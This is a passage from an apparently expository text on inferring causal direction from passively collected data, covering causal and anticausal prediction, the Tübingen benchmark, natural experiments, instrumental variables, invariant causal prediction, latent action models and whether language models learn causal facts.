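where M is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y. The objection to this model is that it needs a coincidence. The share of cases near any value y is proportional to 2 − |y|, and so is the spread of X there. If Y were the cause, its distribution would happen to match the mechanism, which is just what independent mechanisms rule out. But if the world did work this way, the four steps would still name X as the cause, and more data would only make them more confident.

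### Causal and anticausal prediction

The principle also has consequences for ordinary machine learning. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting an effect from its cause causal prediction, and predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a particular digit causes the image.

Predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect should benefit differently from unlabelled data, meaning extra inputs without the answers. Unlabelled inputs improve a model's estimate of P(input). If the input is the cause, P(input) contains no information about P(answer | input), so the extra inputs should not help. For example, ten thousand more records of how much weedkiller gardeners used would not help a model predict which doses kill weeds if the records don't include which weeds died.

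If the input is the effect, its distribution is a mixture of what the different causes produce. Suppose an illness raises a blood marker from about 10 to about 20. Thousands of readings from undiagnosed people will form two clusters with a gap near 15. A couple of diagnosed patients are then enough to show which cluster contains the ill people.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published experiments. Of 31 regression datasets, they judged seven to be anticausal and nine causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016, the smallest value their test can give with seven datasets) and made little difference in the causal ones (p = 0.65). There are few datasets, and the researchers classified them by their own judgement, though before the analysis.

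*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger check on language tasks, treating whichever text or label existed first as the cause. Summarising an article is causal because the article came before the summary. Predicting from a review whether the reviewer liked a film is anticausal because the opinion came before the review. Unlabelled data improved results by an average of 0.04 points across 55 causal tasks and 1.70 points across 50 anticausal tasks (p = 0.011).

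Jin and colleagues also looked at domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model trained on one kind of text to work on another. It should work better for causal tasks, because a change in the inputs doesn't change the mechanism. The average gain was 5.18 points over 22 causal tasks and 1.26 over 11 anticausal ones. They warn that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others. The gains also varied so much that the gain on any one task is weak evidence of its direction. For unlabelled data in the causal tasks, the standard deviation was 4.23 points.

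A more direct test used translations whose original language was known. Jin and colleagues trained models on a growing share of the text, counted the bits each model needed to encode the next portion, and added these up. The Kolmogorov inequality implies that encoding the original and then its translation should take fewer bits than the reverse order. This held in five of the six datasets, the exception being French translated into English. For English translated into Spanish, the total was 2,080 kilobits with the original first and 2,427 with the translation first. Chance alone would produce at least five successes out of six about one time in nine, so this is suggestive at most.

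### Learning speed

Bit counts like these rise with slow learning as well as with a poor final fit. Slow learning matters here because two directions that can represent the same joint distribution end up fitting equally well. Similarly, Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* that next-word training gives a text and its reversal the same likelihood, and offers this as the reason models trained on reversed text can do about as well as ordinary ones. Any sign of direction would have to come from how the models learn.

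Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed inferring causal direction from how quickly a model adapts to change. Suppose A causes B, and each has ten possible values. One model learns P(A) and P(B | A), and the other learns P(B) and P(A | B). If P(A) changes but P(B | A) does not, the first model has to relearn only 9 numbers, while the second has to relearn 99. In 10,000 simulated runs, the first model typically adapted faster, and the difference was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples.

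Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found this explanation incomplete, because the standard bounds on how fast such training converges depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many have to change. When the change is to the cause, the squared distance is at least K times larger for the wrong model, where K is the number of possible values. When the change is to the effect, the wrong model may have a shorter distance to move, and in one set of simulations it adapted faster.

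Le Priol and colleagues also found that the simulation Bengio's group used tended to make the effect's distribution more even than the cause's, so the direction was already visible in the observational data. With a more symmetric simulation, the correct model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause and none after changes to the effect. The method also needs data from before and after some change, which a single set of observational records may not contain.

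*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) drops that requirement. It proposes training one network in each direction and treating the direction that converges faster as causal, and it includes a proof that prediction from cause to effect converges sooner. The rule cannot work for every pair of variables, because in the Gaussian example X and Y are interchangeable after rescaling and the two networks would face identical tasks. The main remaining step, according to the paper, is validation on benchmarks beyond the Tübingen pairs.

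### The Tübingen pairs

The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are real datasets of two variables with a known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature. Mooij and colleagues assembled 100 of them from 37 sources, and the collection has since grown to 108. Several pairs can come from one source, such as a shellfish's age paired with each of four measures of its weight, so the standard score weights the pairs to make each source count equally.

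On 95 of the pairs, Hoyer's method was right 63% of the time, plus or minus 10 points. Mooij and colleagues compared 37 variants of different methods. They calculated that with so many attempts, an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be statistically significant, and the benchmark's pairs were equivalent to 37 independent ones. Some other methods look for shared information between one variable's distribution and the curve linking it to the other. These did no better than chance when the researchers added noise a billionth the size of the normal variation, because rounding in the original measurements had been affecting their results.

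Later papers reported higher accuracies, but *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) found that much of the improvement came from how the methods were scored. Stienstra ran several methods on nearly the same pairs, required an answer for every pair, and allowed no tuning. SLOPE scored 77.2%, compared with a published 82.4% that left out the pairs for which it gave no answer. RECI, often quoted at 77.5%, scored 70.7%, in line with its developers' own figure.

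Stienstra's method has no fitted parameters. It sorts one variable by the other and compresses the result with the file compressor bz2, on the theory that the effect varies more smoothly when sorted by its cause. On real pairs it scored 74.7%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 85%. On noise-free relationships, where the theory predicts chance performance, it was right 78% of the time for one curve and never for another, because rounding interacts with a curve's shape. Its success on real pairs may therefore have little to do with causation. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that the Tübingen causes take discrete values more often than the effects do, another cue that a method might use without detecting any causal asymmetry.

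Results on simulated pairs depend heavily on whether the data fit the method's assumptions. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) reports that RESIT, an additive-noise method, was right on all 100 pairs with additive noise but on only 5 of 100 pairs in which the noise multiplied the effect. That is much worse than guessing, so a failed assumption can systematically reverse the answer, as in the contrived model of the uniform data.

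The benchmark contains only pairs in which one variable affects the other, so it does not test how methods handle hidden common causes. In a simulation, Stienstra's compressor gave much weaker scores to pairs that only shared a hidden cause, so a weak score could serve as a warning, but SLOPE's scores could not be used this way.

### Simulations that reveal the answer

For larger graphs, researchers rely mostly on simulated data, and the data from many simulators reveal the causal order by accident. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) traced this to variance in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (a DAG is a causal graph without loops). In a chain where each variable equals the one before it plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order.

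Reisach and colleagues found that in standard linear simulations, an average of over 94% of causal paths run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. They built a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. This baseline matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods that search for a graph by gradual optimisation. When the researchers rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse, and the baseline was no better than a random order. In real data, variances depend on the choice of units, and in measurements of proteins in cells, the share of such paths was 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

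Rescaling does not remove every sign of causal order. In the same chain, the correlations between neighbouring variables are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, rising along the causal order. Someone who knows how the simulator works can use this pattern to distinguish a chain from its reverse, even though the two are Markov equivalent. The simulator uses equal weights and equal noise at every step, but real systems need not, so the pattern may not appear in real data.

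*CausalArena* (2026) compares many methods with a random-order baseline on ten types of simulated graph. The baseline scored between 0.27 and 0.31, PC between 0.25 and 0.35, and a method based on Shimizu's result between 0.18 and 0.23. GIES, which also uses data from interventions, scored between 0.42 and 0.61.

### Reading direction out of a trained network

A predictive network may not retain a sign of causal direction even when the data contain one. In both the uniform and the Gaussian example, a network trained with squared error to predict Y from X learns to output X, and one trained to predict X from Y learns to output Y/2. The networks compute the same functions wherever both examples have data, although the direction can be identified only from the uniform data. The two examples differ in the shape of the noise, which training with squared error discards.

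A model of the whole joint distribution could retain signs of causal direction. A researcher could generate pairs from the model and run the additive-noise test on them, without access to the original data. But the model would have to capture the noise accurately, and some methods are sensitive to rounding, which suggests that small errors could matter.

Two studies examined the internals of TabPFN, a network for tabular data that was trained only on simulated datasets. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to turn the network's frozen activations into a causal graph, and found the causal information concentrated in the middle layers. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) ran TabPFN on simulated data with known graphs and trained a logistic regression on the attention weights between pairs of columns. Information about the graph was spread across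 the six attention heads, and single heads reached only about 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

These results show that a decoder trained on many simulated datasets with known graphs can recover part of the graph. Some of that success may come from distinguishing linked columns from unlinked ones, which association alone can reveal. The network and the decoders also learned from simulated tables, so both may rely on regularities like those Reisach and colleagues found. Testing the decoders on real pairs of variables with a known causal direction would help settle this.

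*FoundCause* (2026) trained a network on simulated causal models, with the correct arrows as its explicit target. On the Tübingen pairs, the network was right 76.5% of the time by simple count but 68.4% with the standard weights, slightly below two older methods made for pairs (69.8% and 68.9%). A probe of a network trained for prediction, rather than to find causal direction, probably won't do better.

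Causal direction is easier to infer from records with a time order, because a later event cannot cause an earlier one. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) trained transformers to forecast several time series at once and measured how sensitive each forecast was to each past value. These sensitivities recovered the causal graph, and in difficult cases they did so much better than the leading specialised algorithms. The time order gave the direction of each link, and the network identified which past values mattered. An unrecorded cause that affected one series earlier than another would also make forecasts of the second sensitive to the first, even with no causal link between them.

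Small transformers can learn to represent a hidden cause if doing so helps them predict their training data. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trained networks to predict the next symbol in data generated from a causal model. The networks' internal vectors separated the common cause from its effects, and another direction tracked the evidence about the cause's value. The researchers could interpret these directions because they had written the causal model themselves.

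*Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) compares the two causal directions by using a pretrained large language model, without further training, to calculate how probable a pair of event sequences is under each one. On data from monitoring computer systems, this identified the direction better than standard statistical methods. The method relies on patterns in the events, unlike a model that guesses causes from the names of variables. It also differs from the probes in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which recover a causal direction already stated in the prompt. But the comparison assumes that one sequence causes the other.

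A network that has learned to use better evidence may still rely on correlation. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) found that a model could learn causal direction from records of interventions, but that observational records in the same input suppressed this ability. Erasing the observational records, or replacing the activations at those records in two of the early layers, restored it immediately. The model had learned to rely on correlation because it gave the right answer for most pairs of variables in training.

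## Interventions hidden in passively collected data

Passively collected data sometimes contain hidden interventions, which are variation that came from outside the system under study and that nobody planned as an experiment. This variation may or may not be labelled. The data still count as observational because whoever collected them did not set any variable. Economists and epidemiologists call the clearest cases natural experiments.

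Such variation can distinguish causal structures that would otherwise produce the same data. In the coin records, X and Y agree in 90% of cases whether X drives Y, Y drives X, or an unrecorded coin drives both. Suppose that in one year something outside the system made X equal 1 in 80% of cases. Y would then equal 1 in 74% of that year's cases if X drives Y, and in 50% otherwise. The comparison works only if the outside influence acted on X alone, which cannot be confirmed from the records.

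### Where hidden interventions come from

Lotteries come closest to a deliberate experiment. In 2008, more low-income adults in Oregon wanted public health insurance than the state had places for, so it drew names to decide who could apply. Because the draw was random, researchers could later compare winners and losers using ordinary hospital records.

A policy change also comes from outside the system being studied, but it usually affects everyone it covers at once. After Ireland banned the sale of smoky coal in Dublin in 1990, soot in the city's air fell sharply, and researchers compared death rates before and after. Since death rates can fall for other reasons, researchers also need to compare Dublin with places that had no ban.

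Cut-off rules avoid this problem by treating nearly identical people differently at the same time. In Wales, people born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for the shingles vaccine, and people born earlier were not. Eyting, Xie and colleagues used this rule in *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (2025) to test whether the vaccine affects dementia. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people would be misleading, because people who accept vaccines tend to look after their health in other ways. People born a week apart should be alike, but 0.01% of those just too old to be eligible got the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those a week younger.

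The design fails if another programme used the same birth date, but the team looked for one and found none. The paper's supplement also shows that the two groups were alike beforehand in ten other leading causes of illness and death. *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease* (Xie, Eyting and colleagues, 2025) reports that natural experiments in Wales and Australia both suggest that the vaccine prevented or delayed dementia diagnoses.

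Inherited gene variants are another source of hidden interventions. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random, so chance decides who inherits a variant that changes a habit or the level of a substance in the blood. Using such variants to study cause and effect is called Mendelian randomisation. For example, some variants common in East Asia make alcohol unpleasant, and carriers drink less. In ordinary records, Chinese men who drank moderately had fewer strokes than men who drank nothing. When Iona Millwood and colleagues compared men by their genes in 2019, stroke risk rose steadily with genetically predicted drinking.

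The method assumes that the variant affects stroke only through drinking. Women in the same study hardly drank, and the variants did not predict their strokes, which supports the assumption. Ancestry can still confound the result, because groups with different ancestors differ in both genes and diet. The variant may also be inherited with a neighbouring variant that affects stroke directly.

Equipment faults can also help separate causation from association. If a worn infusion pump delivers 20% less of a drug than the nurse programmed, the dose no longer depends only on how ill the patient is. That advantage disappears if nurses keep the worn pumps for the least urgent patients.

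Many datasets contain logs or video of people and machines acting on objects. A robot's log contains thousands of interventions, but whoever chose the actions usually did so for reasons that may also affect the outcome.

### An effect from a random letter

Suppose a health service sends a letter recommending a treatment to a random half of 2,000 patients. Without the letter, 20% take the treatment and 50% recover. With it, 60% take the treatment and 54% recover. The letter therefore moves 40 in every 100 patients into treatment and adds 4 recoveries. If it works only by getting people treated, all 4 extra recoveries are among those 40 patients:

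effect = (0.54 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.10.

The treatment raises these patients' chance of recovery by ten percentage points. The letter is an instrumental variable, like the clinic's stock of a drug in the discussion of confounding.

The table gives one set of invented figures that would produce these results. The health service sees only the last row.

| Patients who take the treatment | Share of patients | Recover without letter | Recover with letter |
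|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Only if they get the letter | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Never | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| All patients | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Across both halves, 800 patients take the treatment and 45% of them recover, compared with 57% of the 1,200 who do not. This comparison makes the treatment look harmful because the patients who always take it are the sickest.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

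- The letter changes how many people take the treatment. The records can confirm this.
- Who gets a letter has nothing to do with their chance of recovery. A random draw guarantees this, apart from chance differences.
- The letter affects recovery only through the treatment. If it also advised rest, and that advice added one recovery per 100 patients, the true effect would be 7.5 points.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the letter recommends.

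If the last assumption fails, the formula can give an effect that is too low for every group of patients. Suppose that 50% of patients take the treatment only if they get a letter, and 10% only if they do not. The letter still raises uptake by 40 points. If treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 points in the first group and 30 in the second, the letter raises the overall recovery rate by 5 − 3 = 2 points, and the formula gives an effect of 2 / 0.4 = 5 points.

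Violations bias the estimate more when the letter has little effect on uptake. If it raised uptake by only 5 points, and its advice about rest led to one extra recovery per 100 people, the estimate would rise by 20 points. Even a sound estimate applies only to people who took the treatment because of the letter, not to the 20% who always take it.

### Invariant causal prediction

Instrumental variables require someone to recognise the instrument and know which variable it acts on. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a method that needs neither. It needs only data from several environments. If nothing acts directly on an outcome, the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment. The method searches for sets of variables with this property:

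1. Divide the data into environments, for example by hospital or year.
2. List every possible set of candidate causes, including the empty set.
3. For each set, test whether the outcome depends on it in the same way in every environment. In a linear model, this means the same coefficients and the same spread of errors.
4. Report only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

Suppose a farm's harvest equals its fertiliser use plus noise, and its sales equal its harvest plus noise, where each noise term has variance 1. Fertiliser use has variance 1 in the first environment. In the second, an erratic supplier raises that variance to 4.

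| Used to predict the harvest | Coefficients and error variance, first environment | Second environment | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | error 2 | error 5 | no |
| Fertiliser | 1, error 1 | 1, error 1 | yes |
| Sales | 0.67, error 0.67 | 0.83, error 0.83 | no |
| Fertiliser and sales | 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | yes |

Two sets of variables pass, and fertiliser is the only variable in both, so the method identifies fertiliser as a cause. The most accurate model also uses sales, but sales are an effect of the harvest.

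If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the method has at most a 5% chance of naming any false cause, however many sets it tries. This is because the set of true direct causes passes its test with probability at least 95%, and whenever it passes, step 4 cannot report anything outside it. The proof assumes that nothing outside acted on the outcome itself and, in the standard version, that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes.

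This caution often produces an empty answer. If the second environment had changed only the noise in sales, the harvest would have variance 2 in both environments, the empty set would pass, and the answer would be empty. The same happens with a single environment, or when two sets with no variable in common both pass. When the assumptions fail, usually no set passes, and the answer is also empty. An empty answer therefore means that the method could not identify the causes from these environments, not that there are none.

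Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, using measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each had one gene deleted. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other, without using the identity of the deleted genes to define the environments. To check whether one gene affects another, they held back the strain in which the first gene was deleted. The method predicted eight checkable pairs, and six were correct, compared with 9.2% for random guessing. Two methods that search for causal graphs got two out of eight. But their method made no prediction for nearly all of the roughly nine million possible pairs. A looser setting gave 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

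The environments can also come from data collected without an experiment. In a second test, Peters and colleagues looked for causes of getting a university degree in records of 4,739 American pupils, whom they divided by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Only test scores and having a father without a degree had effects clearly different from zero. Peters and colleagues call the effect of test scores plausible but say that the truth is hard to verify. An unrecorded trait such as ambition could raise both test scores and the chance of a degree, but the standard version of the method assumes that there is no such trait.

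### What a network keeps from pooled data

Networks usually train on a mixture of data from many environments. If the records don't identify the environment, the mixture can hide the intervention completely. A network trained on only the treatment and recovery data from the letter records learns recovery rates of 45% and 57%. A hospital that sent no letters and gave a harmful treatment could have produced the same data. By the earlier argument about weights, examining the network's internals could not distinguish the two hospitals.

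If the records include the letter, or something that reveals it, such as a referral code, the network can learn four rates.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 30% recover | 55% recover |
| Letter | 50% recover | 60% recover |

Treated patients still do worse in both rows, so these rates alone would again suggest that the treatment does harm. Finding the ten-point effect requires weighting the rates in each row by how many patients took the treatment, which gives an overall recovery rate of 50% without the letter and 54% with it, and then dividing the difference by the rise in uptake. A network trained only to predict recovery can do so without storing uptake, but a model of the whole record, such as a language model trained on complete patient files, would have to learn it.

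A network may represent the environment even if no column records it, because dates, document layouts and scanner noise can all reveal it. The scanner classifiers described under confounding needed only a small patch of tissue to identify the scanner. Using such a cue can reduce the network's training error whenever the environment helps predict the data. This does not require causal knowledge, although Richens and Everitt proved that a system that performed well under every possible change would need it.

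### Confounded action logs

A logged action that was chosen in response to the situation is not a clean intervention, because it is associated with everything that prompted it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two networks that learn to drive from a human driver's recordings. One is given the whole view from inside the car, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on, and on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians.

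The same failure occurred in simple games. When the player's previous action was printed in a corner of the Pong screen, the network predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. In an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator, a network that saw the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better than a network that did not, but it covered 54% of the distance and had about twice as many collisions. Held-out recordings cannot reveal the error, because the brake light and the braking occur together there too.

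Their remedy was to intervene. They trained one network that could choose actions using any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagreed. The problem persists in robotics. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood beside it, and *GABRIL* (2025) tries to prevent such errors by using records of where people look.

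A log can also be misleading about the results of actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, but the log records only which box the expert opened and what was inside. Every opened box in the log contains the prize, so P(prize | open box 1) = 1. For someone who does not know where the prize is, P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2.

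Suppose a system picks a box by imitating the log of the expert's choices. If it then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it predicts with certainty that it will win. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They distinguish it from the usual problem of confounded training data because the system's model of the expert is correct. The error comes from using the system's own action as evidence about where the prize is. They recommend treating the system's actions as interventions, but stress that calculating their effects requires the causal structure.

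Passively collected data can show how often an uninformed choice succeeds if the people who act differ in what they know. Suppose a novice who guesses opened 10% of the boxes and the expert opened the rest. The log would then show a prize 95% of the time. If it also records who opened each box, a model can learn that the expert finds a prize 100% of the time and the novice 50%. The novice's rate is the one that applies to an uninformed choice. If the log omits the names, the 95% could equally come from an expert who makes a mistake one time in twenty.

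### Learning how to experiment by watching

Some logs contain experiments, and a network can learn from them how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent only by imitation on simulated systems of five variables whose causal links changed every time. In each demonstration, an expert set every variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the best intervention for maximising one of the variables.

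D never influenced E in the training systems, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test systems. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal strategy than to rules based on correlation. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered, it experimented on the right five even when that combination had not appeared in training. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could also generalise such strategies when its prompt contained examples with explanations.

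The agent had to intervene at test time because observing the new system was not enough. Its weights therefore contained a procedure for finding causes, but it could find out whether D influenced E in a new system only by experimenting. Someone who inspected the trained weights might learn how to run the experiments but would not learn their results. Language models are also trained on reports of experiments that people have already carried out, which are a separate source of causal knowledge.

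### Inferring actions from video

Video is an enormous record of people and machines acting on the world, but it rarely includes labels for the actions. A latent action model tries to infer them. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, describes the standard method, LAPO, in three stages:

1. One network looks at two successive frames and produces a short code. A second network uses the first frame and the code to predict the second frame. Training reduces the prediction error, and the limit on the code's size is meant to make it describe only what changed.
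2. The first network adds codes to the whole video collection, and a third network learns to predict the code from the current frame.
3. A small set of videos with known actions is used to translate codes into real actions.

Google DeepMind applied the idea on a larger scale in Genie (2024), which generates environments that a user can control. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, October 2026) introduced a later model in the series that simulates interactive worlds in real time. A user can act in such a world and watch what follows. For models trained on inferred actions, whether the responses can be treated as causal knowledge depends on whether the codes stand for actions.

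Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, illustrates the difficulty with a video of a television that occasionally changes channel. The set may be broken, or someone off-screen may have a remote control, and the video looks the same either way. Schur proves that it is generally impossible to tell which explanation is right from videos of a single demonstrator.

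Knowing who was watching can help. If the channel changes in 30% of minutes for one viewer and 60% for another, the viewers must be acting differently, provided that they affect the television only through their actions. That condition is the letter's third assumption, and it would fail if one viewer owned an older television.

Two different rates are still not enough to recover what the button does. Perhaps the set never changes by itself, and the viewers press the button in 30% and 60% of minutes. Or perhaps it changes by itself in 30% of minutes, the first viewer never presses the button, and the second presses it in 43% of minutes. Schur proves that the actions and their effects can be recovered, apart from their names, if the viewers' habits vary enough. With only two possible actions, his condition amounts to having one viewer who always presses the button and another who never does.

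Lachapelle's conditions for LAPO require, among other things, that different actions always have different effects and that any two actions sometimes occur in the same situation. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given situation, the current frame is enough to predict the next one, and the code can be empty.

Lachapelle also assumes that the current frame and the action fully determine the next frame, but in real footage other things move as well. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove for a linear version of the model that training on prediction error makes the code include these other movements. This happens because the second network has to predict them and gets information about them only from the code.

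Researchers tested whether a model's code for the change between two video frames described only the action. They used robot videos and copies in which a simulated robot of a different type performed the same actions, and computed a code from the original's first frame and the copy's second frame. If the code had described only the action, the model would have predicted the original robot's next position. Instead, its prediction looked like the copy. Compared with ordinary predictions, image quality was 1.9 decibels worse when judged against the copy's frame and 7.3 decibels worse when judged against the original's.

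A small number of true action labels helps a great deal. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated bodies learning to run, hop and walk in front of moving backgrounds. Using the true actions for about 2.5% of the data while learning the codes improved the agents' performance by a factor of more than four on average, to 44% of the score of an agent trained with every label. Using the same labels only afterwards, to translate finished codes, worked much less well.

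Even a model that receives actions as input may ignore them. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, report that when a scene contains motion the agent does not control, a model's predictions for different actions can become indistinguishable while its training error keeps falling. Action codes inferred from video, however, can be useful even when they are imperfect. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found that codes learned from varied real-world video were mostly tied to positions relative to the camera. Once a controller was trained to translate known actions into these codes, the model could be used for planning about as well as models trained on labelled actions.

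### Looking for a marker of environment

Someone reading a network's internals could look for a hidden intervention in three steps:

1. Find a feature that divides the training records into groups. If the collectors noted dates, sites or devices, a probe can test whether the network represents them. Otherwise, the reader can group the records by their activations.
2. Find out what distinguishes the groups in the world, such as a new supplier or a change in the rules.
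3. Check whether one variable, such as uptake of a treatment, jumps between the groups while earlier characteristics such as age stay the same, as Eyting and colleagues did for other illnesses.

If the groups pass these checks, the reader can use them as an instrument or as environments for invariant causal prediction. Both uses require the original records or an accurate model of them, because the feature shows only which group a record belongs to.

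Peters and colleagues' guarantee allows patients to be grouped by anything that the outcome does not affect. But a network trained to predict recovery has many features that track recovery, and some of them draw on its consequences, such as an early discharge date. Grouping patients by discharge date would produce two groups with very different recovery rates at the same level of treatment, which would look like an outside change to recovery even though nobody intervened. Deciding whether a feature reflects a cause or a consequence of recovery requires knowing how the records were produced.

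The reader would also have to assume that the outside event affected the outcome only through the variable in question. A network trained on the patients' records might perfectly represent which patients got the letter, but it could not show whether the letter also advised rest unless the records included the letter's text.

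## Causal claims learned from text

Language models learn mostly from text, which is observational data because the people who collect it don't control the variables it describes. But many of the writers ran experiments or had read about them, so the text contains reports of experiments and explicit causal claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

This weakens the argument that a network's weights cannot separate the forward, reverse and hidden-coin worlds. That argument assumed that training uses only samples from the distribution the three worlds share. Suppose the training text also includes ten laboratory notes in which someone set X to 1, and Y came out as 1 in nine of them. In the forward world Y equals 1 with probability 0.9 after such an intervention, and in the other two worlds with probability 0.5. The notes therefore favour the forward world over either rival by

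(0.9 / 0.5)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 40 to 1.

The network's weights can depend on those notes, so reading the weights can now shift the odds.

Training does not check whether the reports are true, however. A model trained to predict the next word does better by learning whatever people often write, including their mistakes. Suppose the writers in some field assert a causal link for 90% of the links that exist and for 30% of those that do not. If a model reproduced their writing perfectly, finding such a claim in it would triple the odds that the link exists. A reader who began at even odds should then be 75% confident, just as she would be if she had found the claim in the literature herself.

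### Repeating, inferring and discovering

A language model that correctly answers that altitude affects temperature may be repeating a sentence from an encyclopaedia, or it may have inferred the answer from described data, such as a report of thermometer readings taken on a climb. To count as a discovery, the link must be new to people as well as to the model. A model that combined two published experiments into a conclusion nobody had drawn would have made a discovery, but the experimenters would have supplied the causal evidence. A correct answer alone does not show whether the model repeated, inferred or discovered the link.

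### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models only repeat. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Observational data alone cannot settle causal questions, by the causal hierarchy theorem.
2. Causal facts can themselves appear in data, as sentences.
3. A language model learns which causal statements tend to go with which questions, and this is a correlation like any other.
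4. So when a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the training data contained the fact and reproducing it reduced the training error.

They illustrate the second step with chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, which correlate across countries. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Half of the rich ones eat a lot of chocolate and, independently, half win many prizes, while poor countries do neither. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, 50% win many prizes. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share of prize-winners at 25%. A table of chocolate and prizes is not enough to predict this result, but anyone who has also read that wealth drives both and that chocolate has no effect on prizes can work it out.

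The fourth step is a conjecture, as Zečević and colleagues state. Proving it would require identifying the process that put the facts into the training text, showing that answering with those facts minimizes training error, and showing that models give those answers. The researchers consider the first two tasks infeasible or nearly so, and tested only how well models answer. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 was right 45% of the time, and two other models 50% and 20%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all 20 right. GPT-4 got them all right without examples, although an earlier version of the study was online before GPT-4 was trained. The wrong answers show that the older models reasoned badly, but they are weak evidence about where right answers come from.

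One reply is that the origin of a fact does not matter to someone who wants to use it. Zečević and colleagues themselves grant that a model is causal with respect to a question if it can supply the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from. A doctor could consult a model that reliably repeats causal facts as she would a textbook.

The main objection is to the word "only" in the fourth step. Butkus and Kriegeskorte point out in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (2025) that passively observed data need not be observational in Pearl's sense, because text describes interventions. A network might use these descriptions to infer causes that aren't stated in the text.

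### Familiar pairs and stated correlations

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the names of the variables in the Tübingen pairs benchmark, but no measurements. The models identified the causal direction with high accuracy. Zečević and colleagues object that this is no evidence of causal inference, since pairs like altitude and temperature are common knowledge. They also doubt some of the benchmark's answers, particularly for the pair of the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk.

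Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a benchmark, Corr2Cause, that uses letters for variables to remove common knowledge from the questions. They generated all 6,325 distinct causal graphs with two to six variables and listed in words which variables correlate and which are independent. Each question then proposes a causal relation, which counts as valid only if it holds in every graph of the Markov equivalence class.

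For example, if A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables, then "A directly causes C" is valid, because C must be a collider. If instead A, B and C all correlate, but A and C are independent given B, then "A directly causes B" is invalid, because chains and forks fit this pattern equally well.

Few of the proposed relations are valid, so Jin and colleagues used the F1 score, which rewards finding valid relations and penalizes accepting invalid ones (100 is perfect). GPT-4 scored 29, against 20 for random guessing, and the best of the 17 models scored 33. Training on the benchmark's own examples raised one model's score to 95, but it fell to 68 when the researchers replaced A, B, C with Z, Y, X, and to 55 when they rephrased the proposed relations.

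### Newer models on the same test

Models that reason at length before answering do much better, even though the variables are still bare letters.

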